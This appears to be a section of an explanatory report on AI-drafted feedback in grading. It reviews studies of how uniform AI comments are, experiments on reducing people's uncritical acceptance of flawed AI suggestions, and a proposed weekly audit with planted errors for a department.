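In grading, similar comments can be good. If two students both write "substitutes" when the rubric requires "substitutes in consumption", they should probably get the same comment. If one gets a full explanation and the other only a hint, the second has reason to complain. But if two students have different problems and get the same comment, it probably doesn't fit the work of at least one of them.

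AI feedback can be inconsistent as well as repetitive. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reports that comments on one task in the mock statistics exam varied substantially among students who had done equally well. Only some of these students received an explanation of the underlying concept. The paper acknowledges that human instructors might be no more consistent.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compares comments by six language models with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on the same writing assignments. The models' comments were 27% to 50% more alike than the teachers', as measured with embeddings. When the researchers masked quotations from the essays and suggested wording, the gap widened to between 48% and 59%. Much of the variety in the models' comments had come from inserting each student's words into similar remarks. Comments can therefore be specific,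 as those written with FeedbackWriter's help tended to be, and still follow the same pattern.

The models' comments also covered a narrower range of revisions. Mechanical fixes, such as spelling corrections, appeared in 73% of their comments and 48% of the teachers'. Prompting the models for more diverse comments mostly changed the surface of the text. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) likewise reports that models gave one type of feedback much more often than others, and warns that this could make comments repetitive.

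These comparisons use raw AI output, so they don't show how varied the comments would be after teachers had edited them. The comparison with 61 teachers is also somewhat unfair, because part of the variety in the human comments comes from differences between teachers. A student usually has one teacher per course, whose comments may also be quite repetitive. The loss of variety would be clearer across a whole school system, where thousands of teachers with different habits might all start from the same model's drafts.

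To separate consistency from sameness, a study would need two averages:

consistency = average similarity of comments on work with the same problem

sameness = average similarity of comments on work with different problems

A good grader scores high on consistency (how similar her comments are on essays that share a problem) and low on sameness (how similar they are on essays that don't). Suppose a grader scores 0.80 on consistency and 0.30 on sameness. In a class where 90% of pairs of essays share a problem, the average similarity of all her comments is 0.75. In a class where only 10% do, it is 0.35. She has graded equally well in both classes, so the overall average mostly reflects how similar the students' mistakes were.

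Calculating the two scores requires the students' work, the comments sent with and without AI drafts, and an independent judgement of what was wrong with each piece of work. The AI's own labels can't replace that judgement, because if the AI mislabelled two different problems as the same missing rubric item, its identical comments would count as consistent.

None of the grading studies described here has published these two scores. Tutoria's logs contain many repeated messages, but the teachers had requested a draft for every comment, so there are no comments written without AI drafts to compare them with. The Michigan trial comes closest, because Lu and colleagues have essays and comments from assistants randomly assigned to work with or without AI drafts. They would still need experts to identify the actual problem in a sample of essays from both groups, since two students can miss the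 same rubric item for different reasons. The assistants without AI could also reuse stock comments, so the AI drafts might have made the feedback more varied.

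## What reduces uncritical adoption

People accept fewer flawed AI suggestions when they have to write down a reason for each decision. The main evidence is a randomized experiment in a data science course at an American university, reported in *Think Before You Accept* by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, and the students chose which ones the model should make.

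### Requiring a written reason

The researchers had designed four of the eight suggestions to be flawed, each in its own way:

- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal
- a logically wrong reading of what a possible result would show
- a structure that put the hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal

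The other four suggestions were sound and covered the same subjects. In the main comparison, 65 students clicked to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each choice.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
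| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, all other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Discrimination nearly tripled. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws, while the small rise for sound suggestions could be chance.

Students who would otherwise have accepted everything may account for part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. The published rates imply that students who rejected at least one suggestion accepted about 49% of the flawed ones without the requirement and 30% with it. Those students also took almost three minutes longer over the eight suggestions, or about 22 seconds per suggestion.

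Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Some accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Others relied on a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence always nice", without checking whether the evidence existed. Still others correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but wrote "Not really necessary" each time, which doesn't show how they decided.

In 24 cases, students rejected a fabricated theory suggested by the AI because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and in 18 of those they gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether it was true. A student who rejects a fake theory only because it contradicts her argument might well accept one that supports it.

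Another 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. A software error prevented those who chose "some" from picking more than one, so their later choices can't be used, but the first choice of all 62 still can. Of these students, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to click separately for each suggestion. Requiring eight decisions instead of one therefore made no visible difference to how many students accepted everything. Every student also saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

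Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the writing helped or just the extra time it took. The request for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. They doubt that this explains the result, because acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall, but a suspicious student might have read everything more carefully and still accepted the sound ones. A better test would have the comparison group write something equally long that didn't involve judging the suggestions.

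The students were also revising their own ungraded work in a single session, and half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a grader would normally see. Graders know their subject better, which should help, since some of the students who spotted the fake theory did so from what they already knew about learning. But graders also handle hundreds of comments, and it must be tempting to put less effort into the later reasons.

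### Other safeguards tested in experiments

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced the idea of forcing people to think before they accept an AI's advice. The term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice or click to ask for it.

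When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the cognitive forcing groups. Correct answers rose from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% right. Over-reliance on the full decision, which included the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

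Cognitive forcing didn't improve overall results either. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did much better with it when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages gives about 67% correct instead of 72% in those cases. People who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a department that lets graders choose the software they like best may not get the safest one.

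Deciding first may help less with drafted text, because people can keep both their own answer and the AI's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 employees of a large company use AI drafts to answer questions about staff benefits and travel rules. Each person worked with eight drafts, four of which contained false information. Depending on their group, participants had to write their own answer first, had to read the policy document first, or saw the document's passages most similar to the draft highlighted in color, in each case for half of the drafts.

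None of the three designs significantly reduced the harm from false drafts, though answers were better overall when participants used one. Some people who had written a correct answer added AI text that contradicted it. Only about 11 people tried each design, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The colors also came from embeddings, which handle contradiction badly, so a passage that refuted the draft could be highlighted as strongly as one that supported it.

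Highlighting didn't eliminate uncritical adoption in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) either. Tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions, and some groups also saw highlighted text, the AI's reasoning or both. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none.

A prompt can also ask people a question about the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants who had to identify an assumption behind the plan missed significantly fewer errors than those who had to imagine a key step changing or failing. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", which weakens the researchers' claim that looking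 for assumptions reduces over-reliance. Their adjusted analysis links the assumption prompt to less accurate judgements, but it also reverses the effect of the planted errors, so they may have coded the outcome backwards.

Software can also warn people about particular drafts. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and they did no better than those who saw only an explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording.

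A grading tool could instead flag the drafts that teachers are most likely to edit. Borchers and colleagues' model predicts these edits with modest success, but without using the student's answer. Flags may also make people careless about the unflagged drafts. Suppose 12 of 100 drafts are flawed, and a tool flags 30 drafts, including eight of the flawed ones. A grader who checks only the flagged drafts will send at least four flawed comments.

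Once training is over, it adds no time per comment. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students took about four minutes to read it. Another 17 students read only a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong.

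Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for students who had read just the introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also accepted significantly fewer of the right answers (63% compared with 81%). They were therefore only 14 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, compared with 25 points for students who had read just the introduction.

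The experiment had 36 students, too few to rule out a small benefit from such a text, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. For graders, training on the AI's known mistakes in their own course might work better than a general warning. Michigan's assistants, for example, could learn to recheck an answer whenever the AI accepts "substitutes" as complete.

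### Safeguards built into successful systems

FeedbackWriter improved students' revisions, and its designers took several steps against over-reliance. But Lu and colleagues compared the whole system with a version without AI, so their trial can't show whether any of these steps mattered.

Comment boxes in FeedbackWriter start empty, so graders send an AI draft only if they insert it. If the box already held the draft, they would send the AI's words by default. Starting empty adds one click per comment, and graders may leave out some useful suggestions. But a click is a weak obstacle, as shown by the students who clicked "accept" eight times in a row.

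FeedbackWriter also offers one draft per criterion and highlights the relevant sentences in the essay. This should make checking quicker, because the grader can compare a short comment with a few sentences. Before building the system, Lu and colleagues watched experienced assistants at work. Searching the essay for relevant sentences was especially time-consuming, and several assistants realized they had overlooked mistakes or evidence. But GPT-4o both selects the sentences and decides whether the essay meets the criterion. If it overlooks the paragraph where a student explains how a tax affects sellers, it may mark the point as missing and also fail to highlight the passage that would show the grader the error.

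Four of the five assistants in that early study wanted to reach their own judgement before reading the AI's. FeedbackWriter shows its labels from the start, so judging first takes self-discipline. The machine-learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied withheld drafts until the assistant had finished scoring. But assistants scored first whether or not a draft followed, so the trial didn't test whether scoring first makes a difference. Scoring first also protects the score better than the comment, because an assistant who has settled on seven out of ten can still paste in an explanation that gets the mathematics wrong.

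### Planted errors and audits

Students may not know when a comment is wrong, so a grader can miss the same kind of error all term without finding out. The department can help her notice these errors by planting flawed drafts in her queue and telling her straight away whether she caught each one. Some airports train X-ray screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. But someone has to write believable flaws, graders spend time on comments that no student will receive, and staff may resent the tests if they didn't know about them in advance.

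A department can have a colleague reread a random sample of the AI-drafted comments that graders sent unchanged, alongside the students' work. Graders who expect this audit may check more carefully, and the department learns how many of the comments were wrong. But a grader can escape the audit by changing one word, and it will miss edited comments that kept the draft's flaws. Sampling from all comments avoids both problems.

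None of the experiments described here tested audits or the use of planted errors as training, so a department that tries either one should measure whether it helps.

### Lost time, habituation and rejected good drafts

A required reason takes as long for a sound draft as for a flawed one, so it becomes worse value as the AI improves. Suppose it costs a grader 22 seconds per draft and lowers acceptance of flawed drafts by 24 percentage points, as it did for the students:

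grading time per flawed comment prevented = 22 seconds ÷ (share of drafts that are flawed × 0.24)

| Share of drafts that are flawed | Grading time per flawed comment prevented |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 12% | 13 minutes |
| 4% | 38 minutes |

If a flawed comment wastes 20 minutes of a student's time, the requirement is worthwhile at 12% but not at 4%.

Longer reasons take more effort to write. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who make students justify each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. Tutoria's draft comments averaged 43 words, so a grader under that rule would often write a justification longer than the comment itself.

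The benefit may also wear off. The experiments with prompts lasted about an hour at most, while a grader could see the same prompt thousands of times a year. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way such prompts can backfire. Some of Tao and colleagues' students were already repeating a stock reason within eight suggestions. A department could ask for reasons on a random tenth of drafts, or only on criteria where the AI often errs. That would save time, but graders might check only when the prompt appears.

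Safeguards can also make people reject good drafts, as Puppart and Aru's text apparently did. In their experiment, students who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so slowing people down may not be enough. Requiring written reasons may have avoided this problem because students had to explain rejections too, so rejecting a suggestion was no easier than accepting it. A tool that asked graders for a reason only when they kept a draft would push them toward discarding it.

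### A weekly check for a department

Suppose the graders in a department send 400 comments a week, each with an AI draft available, and the head of department wants to know whether they keep the right drafts. Every week, an experienced colleague takes a random sample of 60 comments, whether or not the grader used the draft. For each one, she reads the student's work and the draft, and decides whether the draft is sound or flawed before she sees the comment that went out. At three minutes each, this takes three hours.

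Each week, the department also adds 20 drafts on essays from earlier years to the graders' queues, with flaws planted in ten of them. No current student receives these comments. The ten sound drafts keep graders from assuming that every draft on an old essay is flawed. Graders know about the tests and learn after each one whether they missed a flaw.

After four weeks, the colleague has judged 240 drafts and the graders have handled 40 planted flaws. The results might look like this, where accepting a flawed draft means that the flaw reached the student:

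| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are flawed | 24 ÷ 240 | 10% |
| Sound drafts accepted | 184 ÷ 216 | 85% |
| Flawed drafts accepted | 14 ÷ 24 | 58% |
| Discrimination | 85% − 58% | 27 points |
| AI errors that reached students | 14 ÷ 240 | 6%, or about 23 a week |
| Planted flaws missed | 18 ÷ 40 | 45% |

The sample included only 24 flawed drafts, so the true acceptance rate for flawed drafts could be from 39% to 76%, and between 14 and 38 AI errors could be reaching students each week. The sample is also too small to rank individual graders, because each of ten graders would have had only two or three flawed drafts.

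The results would justify a trial of written reasons. At 22 seconds per draft, the requirement would take up about two and a half hours of grading a week. If it worked as well as it did for the students, it would stop about ten of the 40 flawed drafts that arrive each week. Other results would justify different steps:

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Graders keep most drafts word for word, but few errors reach students | No new safeguard, and a smaller sample until the next new assignment or software update |
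| Most errors concern one criterion | Rewriting that criterion or switching off its drafts before asking more of the graders |
| Graders accept many flawed drafts on every criterion | A trial of written reasons |
| Graders reject many sound drafts | Showing them good drafts that they discarded, and no extra warnings |
| Graders miss mainly one kind of planted flaw, such as undeserved praise | Training on that kind of flaw |

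To find out whether written reasons work, the department should require them for a random half of the drafts. It would need about 67 flawed drafts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance rate from 58% to 34%, and more if graders differ a lot. The planted flaws and the weekly sample supply about 16 flawed drafts a week, so the trial would take eight or nine weeks. If graders also became more careful with drafts that didn't require a reason, the comparison would understate the benefit.
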